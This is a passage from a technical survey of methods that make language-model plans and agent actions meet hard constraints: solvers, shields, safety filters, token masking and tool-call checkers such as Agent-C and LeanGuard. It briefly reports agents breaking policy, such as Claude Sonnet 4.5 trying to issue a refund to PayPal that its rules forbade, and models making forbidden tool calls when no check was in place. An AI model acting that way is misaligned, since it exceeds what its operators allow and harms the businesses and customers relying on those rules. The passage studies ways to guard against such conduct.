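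Simulated users responded to the suggestions. One accepted them all, and each of the others refused to give up one requirement, such as the budget. The system succeeded if it reached a feasible plan within ten rounds. These are the average success rates across users.

| Version | Christmas trips | Altered benchmark requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the solver's reasons for "unsat" | 63.7% | 80.0% |
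| Users refuse without saying why | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Without the solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The version without the solver had only one round because it had no way to check whether its changes had worked, so its fewer attempts explain part of that gap. The comparison in the second row is fairer. Information about which constraints conflicted added 15 points on the Christmas trips, where 27 of the 39 requests had more than one thing wrong. It added 5 points on the other set, but that set had only 12 requests, too few to show much. On the Christmas trips, users who wouldn't raise their budget were the hardest to satisfy, at 59%. The test didn't measure whether a real traveller would still want the trip after the changes.

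### LLMFP and its nine tasks

The travel system relied on handwritten examples of travel constraints. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, tried to avoid task-specific examples. Their system, LLMFP, treats any planning problem as an optimization problem: choose x to minimize f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0. In their main example, a company buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and ships them to three cafés. Here x is the set of quantities shipped and roasted, f is the total cost, and g and h express limits such as each supplier's capacity.

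LLMFP works in five steps:

1. The model lists the goal, the decisions to make and the constraints.
2. It describes each variable in a structured format, including its source and any limits on it.
3. It writes Z3 code from that description, with up to five more attempts if the code crashes.
4. The system runs the code, and the model puts the result into a standard format and comments on whether it makes sense.
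5. The model reviews the first three steps and rewrites the first one it thinks is wrong, up to five times.

The first step has to find constraints that people usually leave unstated. A roaster can't ship more coffee than it has roasted, and it can't ship a negative amount. If the model omits the second rule, the solver may reduce the cost by shipping negative coffee. The comment in step 4 is meant to catch such results.

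The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method found an optimal plan.

| Task | o1-preview, drafting | GPT-4o, writing Z3 code freely | LLMFP with GPT-4o | LLMFP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee supply | 25.9 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 80.5 |
| Workforce | 47.6 | 10.8 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Facility | 4.8 | 0.6 | 70.7 | 48.2 |
| Task allocation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Warehouse | 66.0 | 2.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 |
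| Blocksworld | 88.4 | 0.0 | 96.2 | 93.0 |
| Blocksworld, meaningless names | 31.9 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 98.0 |
| Movie | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gripper | 52.0 | 4.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Hao and colleagues report averages of 83.7% with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores in the table average slightly lower, at 82.8% and 85.6%, compared with 46.7% for o1-preview.

GPT-4o had the same solver in the second and third columns, but almost always failed when it wrote the code in a single step. Most of the benefit therefore came from the steps before the code. Removing the structured description of variables cut LLMFP's average with GPT-4o on the last four tasks from 87.5% to 0.1%.

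A related system, VLMFP, plans from images. MIT's AeroAstro department reports success rates of about 60% on six two-dimensional tasks and over 80% on two three-dimensional ones.

### Giving the model less to write

One way to reduce translation errors is to fix the important rules in the solver instead of having the model write them. *SafeRun* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does this with five safety rules for running schedules. For example, a week may contain at most two intense sessions, never on consecutive days, and no session may exceed half of the week's distance. The model can only call prepared functions, such as one that makes a given day a rest day. CP-SAT, a constraint solver from Google, then fills in the schedule. If it finds no solution, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to a total of five attempts.

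Chen and colleagues tested five models on 400 combinations of a request and a runner's profile. On average, 79.1% of schedules met every safety rule when the models just had the rules in their prompt, and 97.6% did when the models could write and run their own code. With SafeRun the figure was 100%, because the solver can't return a schedule that breaks its rules. SafeRun helped weaker models most. With the prompt alone, Qwen3.5 reached 62% and GPT-5 reached 99.8%.

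The safety rules don't guarantee that runners get what they asked for. Another language model scored how well each schedule followed the request, and SafeRun averaged 81.5 out of 100, compared with 80.3 for free code and 69.2 for prompting. Every request in the test was compatible with the safety rules, so it is unclear how well SafeRun would handle one that conflicts with them, such as a demand for three hard sessions a week.

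Another option is to give the model a simpler language. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* introduces SDDL, a scheduling language with seven kinds of statement. To say that task a must finish before task b starts, the model writes `before("a", "b")`. A fixed compiler turns the statements into a CP-SAT problem, so the model never writes solver code. The test used 300 problems about scheduling jobs on shared machines and projects with limited resources. The table gives the share of schedules that the separate verifier accepted.

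| Model | Drafting | Writing solver code | Writing SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.0% | 12.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | not tested |

With SDDL, a model with 27 billion parameters nearly matched the best results from much larger ones. Writing solver code helped Claude Opus 4.6 greatly but made Gemini 3 Flash worse. GPT-5.5 did slightly better by drafting schedules, but half of its feasible drafts took at least 37% longer than the best known schedule, while the typical feasible schedule from its solver code matched the best known. Even the best combination in the table failed on more than 40% of the problems, so a good translation is still necessary with a trusted solver.

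### Using the planner to correct the translation

A planner can also help the model fix its files. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes both PDDL files, including the domain file that LLM+P took from an expert. The agent can check the files' syntax, run the planner, or ask a second language model whether the resulting plan fits the original description. It decides which to do next, for up to 50 steps.

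The second model checks for mistakes that the planner can't detect. In one domain, a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs, and the agent's files often let the robot take a ring from underneath another. The planner then returns a plan that is valid according to the files but impossible with real rings. Without the second model, success in this domain fell from 93% to 40%.

PDDLCoder with DeepSeek v4 Flash produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems in four domains. The best earlier system for writing PDDL reached 45.3%, and the best drafting method reached 74.5%. When Laule and colleagues made the agent use the same tools in a fixed order, it reached only 57%. Nine of the 106 problems still ended with a plan that didn't work. The second model can't certify the files it improves, because it is untrusted too.

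Feedback may matter less once a model has been trained on the task. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained small models to write problem files, then let them make up to five repairs using errors reported by a validator and a planner. A typical error was a missing road between two places, which left a truck unable to deliver its package. The planner could solve 9.7% of the syntactically valid files that Llama 3.1 8B wrote before training. Training raised this to 80.1%, and feedback added only 0.6 percentage points.

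Jiang and colleagues also compared the trained Llama model, backed by a planner, with much larger models drafting plans. In a delivery domain, the Llama model scored 78% and the best of the larger models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 56.8%. The comparison is biased toward the Llama model because it had trained on that domain and its score counts files that the planner could solve, which may include files that misstate the request.

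### The case for drafting

People who prefer drafting reply that many goals are hard to formalize. A solver can enforce a connection time of at least 60 minutes, but a passenger who asks for "a comfortable connection" hasn't given a number, and the model has to invent one.

Even business questions can be ambiguous. In the coffee task, one type of question was why the plan used a particular supplier for a particular roaster. The expected response was to recompute the plan without that supplier, which Hao and colleagues admit is confusing even for people. Adding one worked example for each type of question raised the average score on the task by 24 points. This helps when the same types of question recur, but someone has to write the examples.

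In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) also object to the effort of designing external checks and feeding their results back to the model. They report that with a better prompting method, models outperformed human baselines on planning benchmarks without outside tools.

Direct comparisons give mixed results. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* tested seven models on the same problems, both at drafting plans and at writing formal descriptions. It also added a one-sentence rule to each problem, such as a limit on the height of the stacks. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for two of the models, without and with the rule. When writing PDDL, the model first described the problem without the rule and then edited the files to include it.

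| Problems | Gemini 3 Flash, drafting | Gemini 3 Flash, PDDL | DeepSeek V3.2, drafting | DeepSeek V3.2, PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a coin in a house | 93 → 57 | 88 → 57 | 84 → 48 | 58 → 38 |
| Blocksworld | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 | 92 → 48 | 66 → 37 |
| Blocksworld, meaningless names | 88 → 25 | 100 → 55 | 33 → 12 | 99 → 33 |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | 97 → 42 | 71 → 43 | 68 → 25 | 26 → 24 |

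On ordinary problems, DeepSeek did better drafting plans than writing PDDL, but both models did far better with PDDL when the names were meaningless. A model drafting a plan may be relying on what it has read about stacking blocks, while a model writing PDDL only has to copy the rules. The extra rule hurt both approaches badly. To express it in PDDL, a model often has to add new facts to track, such as the height of each stack, and adjust the actions that affect them.

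With 50 blocks and no extra rule, the two models in the table did better by drafting. But DeepSeek V3.2 had its reasoning mode on for those results. With reasoning off, it solved 4% by drafting and 49% by writing PDDL. The formal language also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems in PDDL but only 43% in Z3 code, probably because PDDL has actions built in.

### Which tasks favour which

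Formalization has the clearest advantage when many numbers interact and the user wants the best plan. The battery's limits, for example, take a few lines to write, the same lines work every day, and a solver can choose the cheapest feasible schedule. The advantage also grows with problem size. In Laule and colleagues' tests, simple drafting produced no working plans for problems with more than 100 objects, whereas PDDLCoder solved the largest problem they tried. Formalization also helps when a request may be impossible, because an unsatisfiable core identifies constraints the user could change.

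Drafting does well when the actions are familiar, the problem is fairly small and the model is strong. In the same tests, the simple drafting method matched PDDLCoder at 90% on planning lift journeys and beat it by 97% to 93% on sorting rings, but scored only 56% to PDDLCoder's 94% on scheduling satellite observations. Drafting is also easier to justify for a one-off request, where formalizing the problem could take longer than checking the plan by hand.

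Many real tasks contain both kinds of requirement. An airline's refund rules are the same for every customer, so experts can put them into the solver once, as Chen and colleagues did with the running rules. The model then has to translate only what the passenger wants, and a mistake in that translation could produce an inconvenient flight but not a refund the rules forbid.

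## Third view: every action is checked before it is taken

A certificate for a whole plan is valid only while events unfold as predicted. Suppose a battery is being run on the feasible plan "charge, charge, discharge, charge", and during hour 2 a guest plugs in a car and takes 5 kWh, leaving the battery with 5 kWh instead of 10. If the plan continues, the battery drops to 2 kWh and finishes with 4, which is 1 kWh short. Charging instead of discharging in hour 3 would let it finish with 9.

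Agents that use software tools depart from their plans even more often. An agent rebooking a flight can't know what the passenger will say next or which seats will still be free, and a language model may do something other than what it planned. Supporters of the third view therefore apply the guarantee to each action. Just before the agent acts, a trusted program checks the proposed action against the current state and allows, blocks or replaces it.

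To avoid dead ends such as the one after the battery's second discharge, the program also needs some way of looking ahead.

### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of what the environment might do. One of their examples is a hot water tank, where a learned policy controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. One part of the rule is

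G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

where G means "always" and each X means "one second later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

The rule and the model define a safety game between the environment and the shield. The environment can produce any water level that the model permits, and the shield chooses the valve setting. The shield loses if the system ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the shield can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The standard algorithm for finding it starts with every state that doesn't break the rule, then deletes each state where the environment can leave the shield without an action that stays in the set. Each deletion may leave other states without such an action, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to delete.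 The shield then allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield Alshiekh and colleagues obtain uses two thresholds that don't appear in the rule. It never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, which is too much for a tank already holding 94. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away in the three seconds after it closes.

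The battery is simple enough to do by hand. Working backwards from the 5 kWh it needs after hour 4 gives the following shield.

| Hour | Charge at the start of the hour | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 kWh | charge, discharge |
| 2 | 8 kWh | charge, discharge |
| 2 | 3 kWh | charge |
| 3 | 10 kWh | discharge |
| 3 | 5 kWh | charge |
| 4 | 7 kWh | charge |

Every path through this table is one of the three feasible plans, so a drafter that picks any allowed action each hour will never reach a dead end. The table also covers the guest's car, because the only allowed action at 5 kWh in hour 3 is charging. This was lucky, since no action would have helped if the guest had emptied the battery.

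The designer has to put such surprises in the model to guard against them. Suppose the household may take an extra 1 kWh in any hour. The battery then needs at least 2 kWh after hour 1, 3 kWh after hour 2 and 4 kWh after hour 3, compared with 0, 1 and 3 kWh before. The shield becomes stricter, but it works whether or not the household uses the extra power.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. It is correct because every state in the winning region has at least one action that stays in the region, so the shield never runs out of safe actions. It interferes as little as possible because it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything seen so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the policy did next. Both proofs assume that the model covers everything the environment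 can do. If the environment does something outside the model, the game counts this as a win for the shield, so the shield has no action computed for that case.

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The post-posed kind suits a frozen model because the policy needs no information about the shield. The policy can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one, keeping the result closer to the policy's first choice. A policy trained behind a post-posed shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

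### Keeping a backup plan ready

A table of states is impractical for a car, whose speed and position vary continuously. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, replace the table with an optimization problem that a computer solves at every step. They call this a predictive safety filter.

The policy proposes an input u_L, such as an acceleration. The filter searches for a backup plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that minimizes the difference ‖u_L − u₀‖. Every predicted state and input in the plan must respect the limits, and the plan must end in a terminal safe set, a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could mean standing still. If a safe backup plan can begin with u_L, the filter applies u_L unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input that has a safe backup.

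Suppose a car is 60 metres from a cliff, travelling at 20 m/s, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. The car would then be 39 metres from the edge at 22 m/s and need 48.4 metres to stop. The nearest safe input is to hold the speed constant for that second. This leaves the car 40 metres from the edge, exactly the distance it needs to stop from 20 m/s, so full braking is then the only safe input.

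The filter carries out only the first step of the backup plan before searching again. If the new search finds no plan, the system follows the rest of the last backup plan, and when that runs out, the controller for the terminal set takes over. A failed search is therefore harmless as long as the model is right. The filter's task is also easier than the policy's, since it only has to keep the car safe, not reach a destination. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that the same filter could supervise a learner driver.

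They allow for an uncertain model by tightening the limits. The real state may drift from the prediction, so they surround the predicted path with a tube that widens over time and require the whole tube to stay within the limits. The probability that the system satisfies every constraint at all times is then at least as high as the designer chooses. This is weaker than the shield's guarantee, which holds in every case the model allows.

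Small errors in the model can still leave the filter without a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimization problem for this case. The second problem penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. The system may already have broken a constraint by then, so this method helps it recover from failure but does not prevent it.

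Filters can also be too cautious. Some let the policy act only if the backup can take over after one fixed interval. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this blocks some safe actions, because a backup may become possible only after the policy has continued for longer. For example, a car partway over a railway crossing might still be on the tracks if it stopped after one second, but clear of them if it drove on for three seconds and then stopped. A filter that checks several switching times can accept more of the actions the policy proposes.

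The usual filter also stays close to one proposed path, although a learned policy may produce several plausible ones. For example, the policy might propose passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the average of the two paths would hit it. The filter in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead searches for a safe path that departs as little as possible from the policy's whole distribution of paths. It quantifies the departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

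### When the probabilities are uncertain

A shield that guards against everything another driver might conceivably do would hardly let a car leave the garage. Many shields therefore work with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from there. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 5%. If every action exceeds it, the shield allows only the least risky ones. The agent can then always act, but the threshold no longer holds.

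Calculating the risk of every action in every state beforehand takes too long in a large environment. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that calculates the risks of upcoming actions while the agent is moving. For example, a service robot travelling down a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end. While it travels, the shield works out where the other robots could be when it arrives and how risky each turning would be. The shield then blocks any turning that is too risky compared with the safest one. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the aim was to avoid collisions. Because the shield analyses only the situations that the agent is about to face, it can handle environments that are large or change over time.

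A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that takes an independent 5% risk 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one violation. The probabilities may also be wrong, since they usually come from a limited number of observations. If a robot slips once in 100 trials, the natural estimate is 1%, but a robot that really slips 4% of the time would do at least this well about one time in eleven.

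*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its shield uses a set of possible values for each probability instead of a single estimate, chosen so that the true values lie inside with high confidence. The shield also keeps a violation budget, which is how much probability of breaking the rule the agent is still allowed. An action is admissible only if the expected budget afterwards, under the worst probabilities in the set, is no more than the current budget.

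For example, suppose the budget is 5% and an action could cause an immediate violation with probability up to 2%. If nothing goes wrong, the agent may continue with a budget v of at most about 3.1%, the largest value that satisfies 0.02 + 0.98v ≤ 0.05. The risks can no longer accumulate past the original 5%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates sometimes broke the safety requirement. Their shield met it, and let the agent earn higher rewards as the number of samples grew. The shield suits a designer who can accept a small known risk, but it enforces a hard constraint only if the budget is zero.

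### Checking actions while the model writes them

A program can intervene before a language model finishes writing an action. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program can mask unwanted tokens by setting their probability to zero. Like a preemptive shield, masking limits the options in advance, but the model can't choose anything outside the allowed list.

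Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, use masking to plan household tasks. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and records what it finds, such as "the apple is in the fridge". A language model then writes the plan, using a PDDL description of the actions. If the current state is s and the model has written the partial action u, the mask keeps only

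C(s, u) = {v : u followed by v is the start of an action applicable in s}.

If the fridge is closed, for example, the model can't complete "put the apple in the fridge", but it can write "open the fridge". Once an action is complete, the program updates the state and computes a new mask.

The plan can be proved valid by induction. If the actions so far were applicable and led to state s, the mask allows only an action that is applicable in s, so the longer plan is valid too. The plan works in the real room only if the PDDL description is right and the exploration identified the objects correctly. Most of the remaining failures came from the exploration phase.

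A mask of this kind doesn't look ahead, so the model could open and close the fridge forever. Albinhassan and colleagues add Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and scores them by how close they come to the goal. On ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, the mask and the search each solved less than a third of the tasks alone, but over 95% together. With both, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 63 percentage points higher than a 27-billion-parameter model that chose actions directly from images.

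A mask is reliable only if its information about the state is accurate. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) trains a neural network to read the state from images, such as which numbers are already on a Sudoku board. People don't have to define by hand how to read the images, and the method substantially reduced violations. But if the network misreads a number, the mask can allow a forbidden move.

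### Meta-Ctrl and the value of looking ahead

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds the lookahead into the token probabilities. For each possible next token, the system estimates the probability that the finished plan will satisfy all the constraints, including the goal. It multiplies this estimate by the language model's own probability for the token and picks the token with the highest result. A token that cannot lead to a valid plan gets zero.

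In the battery example, suppose the model gives "discharge" a probability of 60% in hour 1 and "charge" 40%. If the later actions were chosen at random, one in eight continuations would be feasible after discharging and two in eight after charging. Multiplying each probability by the feasible share gives 0.075 for discharging and 0.1 for charging, so the system charges. If it had discharged, a second discharge in hour 2 would score zero.

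Meta-Ctrl tracks the constraints with finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read a sequence. One automaton reads tokens and enforces the format. Another reads whole actions and tracks whether the robot's hands are full, whether the dishwasher is open, which goals the robot has met and similar conditions. For a typical task, a single automaton doing both jobs would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. Separating the jobs reduces this to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes, without changing which plans are valid.

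Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested each part of the system with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of plans that achieved the goal, then the percentage that ran to the end. VirtualHome is another household simulator, used here for 342 tasks, and BEHAVIOR is a harder set of 100 tasks.

| Method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3 / 23.6 | 10 / 16 |
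| Mask for format only | 1.4 / 97.3 | 12 / 20 |
| Classical planner | 47.2 / 84.6 | 13 / 37 |
| Automata with search, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 31 / 77 |
| Automata with a yes/no mask | 81.7 / 87.5 | 33 / 85 |
| Automata with lookahead, assuming random continuations | 90.7 / 97.7 | 36 / 89 |
| Automata with trained lookahead (Meta-Ctrl) | 90.4 / 97.7 | 34 / 89 |

In the second row, where the mask enforced only the format, 97.3% of the VirtualHome plans ran without errors but only 1.4% achieved anything. The model tended to write the shortest well-formed plan. In a related test, where the task was to turn on a light, it wrote only that the character should be next to the light, which was already true.

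The classical planner, Fast Downward, did badly for a different reason. Given the benchmark's own complete PDDL description, it solved nearly every problem, but many of its plans failed when the simulator ran them because the description didn't fully match the simulator or express all of the goals. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how well planners search. Plain search over Meta-Ctrl's automata, without any language model, reached 83.8%, so most of the improvement came from better constraints. The language model and the lookahead together added about 7 points.

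Constraints can make a weak model's plans run, but they can't supply knowledge that both the model and the specification lack. On BEHAVIOR, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of plans that ran from 16% to 89%, but only 34% achieved the goal. OpenAI's o1-preview achieved it 81% of the time without constraints. The BEHAVIOR prompts contain enough information to encode only 24% of the preconditions, compared with 82% for VirtualHome, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues had to take most of the rest from a public database of objects. Their rules for BEHAVIOR also reject 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans.

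The guarantee also has a gap, because Meta-Ctrl enforces only the format when the automata show that a task has no valid plan. That makes sense in a benchmark, where a failed plan does no harm, but a system with hard constraints should return no plan.

In three tasks with a real robot arm, all 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, and the arm completed 51 of them. The other nine failed because the robot misidentified an object or failed to grasp it. Both Meta-Ctrl and Albinhassan and colleagues' system write the whole plan before the robot moves, so they check each action against a predicted state. They would have to observe the battery again and write a new plan to deal with the guest's car.

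### Checking an agent's tool calls

Agents that work with customers act by calling tools, such as functions that look up an order or issue a refund. Many of the rules they must follow concern the sequence of these calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each call with the SMT solver Z3 before the tool runs.

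One rule lets the agent look up an order only if it has already found the customer's ID by email, the order exists, and the order belongs to that customer. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, even though its instructions contained the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

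Agent-C keeps a trace, a record of every call so far with its inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a call, the system adds it to the trace and asks Z3 whether

trace ∧ specification

is satisfiable. The specification covers the complete conversation, so Z3 can fill in later calls as it likes. The answer is "sat" if at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule. Suppose a rule says that the agent must close every file it opens. Opening a file is compliant, because the agent can still close it. Ending the conversation with the file open is not.

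Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant trace stays compliant after any call Agent-C returns. By induction, every conversation that ends normally satisfies the whole specification. The theorem doesn't cover conversations that Agent-C ends with an error, which can happen if the model tries to stop while a required call is outstanding.

Z3 establishes that some list of later calls would comply with the rules, but not that those calls would succeed, so an agent can pass the check and still get stuck. Suppose the rules allow an agent to cancel a passenger's old flight and then book a new one. Cancelling would pass the check even if the new flight were full, unless a rule required the agent to confirm a seat first.

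If the check fails and the model's token probabilities are available, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and has the model generate a new one. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it records an error message that the model receives on its next turn.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, which simulates customers of a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage conformance to the policies and the percentage of tasks the agent completed while following them.

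| Model | Conformance, alone → with Agent-C | Tasks completed, alone → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 → 100 | 71.8 → 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 → 100 | 66.1 → 70.6 |

A task counts as completed only if the agent followed the policies, so agents without the checks get no credit for tasks they finished by breaking a rule. That probably explains part of the improvement. In further tests, where customers tried to get the agent to do something forbidden, no agent with Agent-C did any harm.

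### Repairing a rejected call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further in proving that the checker itself is right. They write the policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a call if at least one rule permits it, no rule forbids it, it meets every applicable requirement, and the system has all the information it needs to decide. The researchers prove in Lean that the program making this decision matches a separate definition of the policy in temporal logic. The policies for three types of customer service take up 583 lines.

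The rules can refer only to the present and the past, as in "the customer has confirmed this exchange". Unlike Agent-C's rule about closing files, they can't require a later action. Stopping therefore never breaks a rule, although it may leave the customer's task half done.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without LeanGuard, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, and with it they made none. The average success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the rate was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without checks. The hints reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because the models repeated the same mistake less often. But the models recovered from only 9% of the refusals by meeting the missing requirement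 and trying again.

A shield would replace the rejected action with any safe one, which may not be what a customer who asked for a refund wants. LeanGuard's repair tool instead tries a finite list of small edits meant to keep the customer's intention, and returns one only if Lean can prove that the policy allows the new call. For example, if an account has used 60 of its 100 units and the agent tries to spend 70 more, the tool can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The designer has to specify which edits preserve the intention, and the proof depends on that specification being right.

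Of 1,613 policy refusals in the tests, 252 were due to a wrong value in the call, which is the kind of mistake an edit can fix. The tool found a proven repair for 88 of them, typically within 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases it redirected a refund to the original payment method. Most of the other refusals needed something no edit could provide, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval.

Sankar and colleagues ran the repair tool only on recorded conversations, so no agent received a repair while it was working. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were often what the task needed, but agents that find the right call on their own may also be better at the rest of the task.

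## Fourth view: execute the longest certified part of a draft and call the solver only for the rest

A cautious way to run the battery is to call a solver every hour with fresh information and carry out only the first action of its plan. This copes with surprises such as the guest's car, but it requires a full run of the solver at every step, even when the next few actions are obvious and a language model could have drafted them all at once.

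Supporters of the fourth view would execute as much of the draft as a trusted program can certify, and call the solver only when the program can certify none of it. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance (CGPA), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*. CGPA tests drafts for cost as well as feasibility, because a schedule can stay within every limit and still place all power purchases in the most expensive hours.

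### One round, step by step

The drafter proposes K actions from the current state. The verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first infeasible transition. If the fourth of four actions would overfill the battery, the candidates are the prefixes of one, two and three actions.

The cost test compares each candidate with what the solver would have spent. Let V(s) be the total cost from state s to the end of the horizon if the system called the solver at every step. Computing V exactly would take all those solver calls, so CGPA uses a cheap estimate V̂, for example from a small neural network. If g is the cost of the prefix, the prefix passes when

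g + V̂(next) ≤ V̂(now) + τ|V̂(now)|.

Here "now" is the current state, "next" is the state after the prefix, and the tolerance τ sets how much extra cost is acceptable. If V̂(now) is 10 and τ is 0.05, the limit is 10.5.

| Prefix length | Cost of prefix, g | V̂(next) | Total | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 10.2 | yes |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 10.3 | yes |
| 3 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 11.1 | no |

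CGPA executes the longest prefix that passes, which here has two actions. The third action would cost 1.6 and reduce the remaining cost by only 0.8. The test considers only the state where a prefix ends, so CGPA would have executed all three actions if their total had been 10.4, even if the total for two had been over the limit.

The drafter then proposes K more actions from the new state. If no prefix passes or the draft is unreadable, the solver supplies one action, the verifier checks it, and the drafter proposes again.

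### Why no infeasible action gets through

Every action that CGPA executes is either part of a drafted prefix that the verifier has already found feasible or a solver action that the verifier has checked individually. Every executed action is therefore feasible, whatever the drafter proposes, as long as the solver can always supply a feasible action.

The proof also assumes that each action leads to the state the verifier predicted. A designer can guard against surprises such as the guest's car by repeating the check just before each action.

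The proof doesn't use the value estimate, so a bad estimate can waste money but can't cause a violation. This is why Zhou and colleagues keep the two tests separate. If a learned score decided feasibility instead, and actions needed at least 0.5 to pass, an overestimate of 0.03 would let through an infeasible action that should score 0.48.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, earlier used a learned estimate to judge whether an action is safe. In their system, a backup policy takes over when a proposed action is riskier than the backup's choice by more than a threshold. This is useful for training a policy in an environment whose dynamics aren't known exactly, but it only keeps the probability of a violation low. CGPA makes a similar comparison with the solver, but it compares costs instead of risks.

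### Is there always a safe fallback?

The assumption that the solver always has a feasible action is strong, because a verifier that checks only individual transitions can accept a prefix that ends in a dead end, such as the four-hour battery's "discharge, discharge". The true V of the empty battery is infinite, but a neural network trained only on states the solver visited may have had no such state in its training data, and could give it an ordinary value. CGPA could then execute both actions and leave the solver with no feasible plan. To prevent this, the designer has to add the minimum charges from the previous section's shield to the verifier's rules.

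*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) avoids the assumption by always keeping a backup plan. At every step, a neural network drafts a complete plan. The system adopts the draft only if it is feasible to the end and scores at least as well as the backup on the control objective. Otherwise it follows the backup. The next backup is the unused part of the current plan, plus one action from a simple controller known to keep the system safe from there on. By induction, a system that starts with a safe plan always has one, and it never needs to run a solver. For example, a battery following "discharge, charge, charge, charge" can ignore any bad draft after hour 1 and charge for the remaining three hours.

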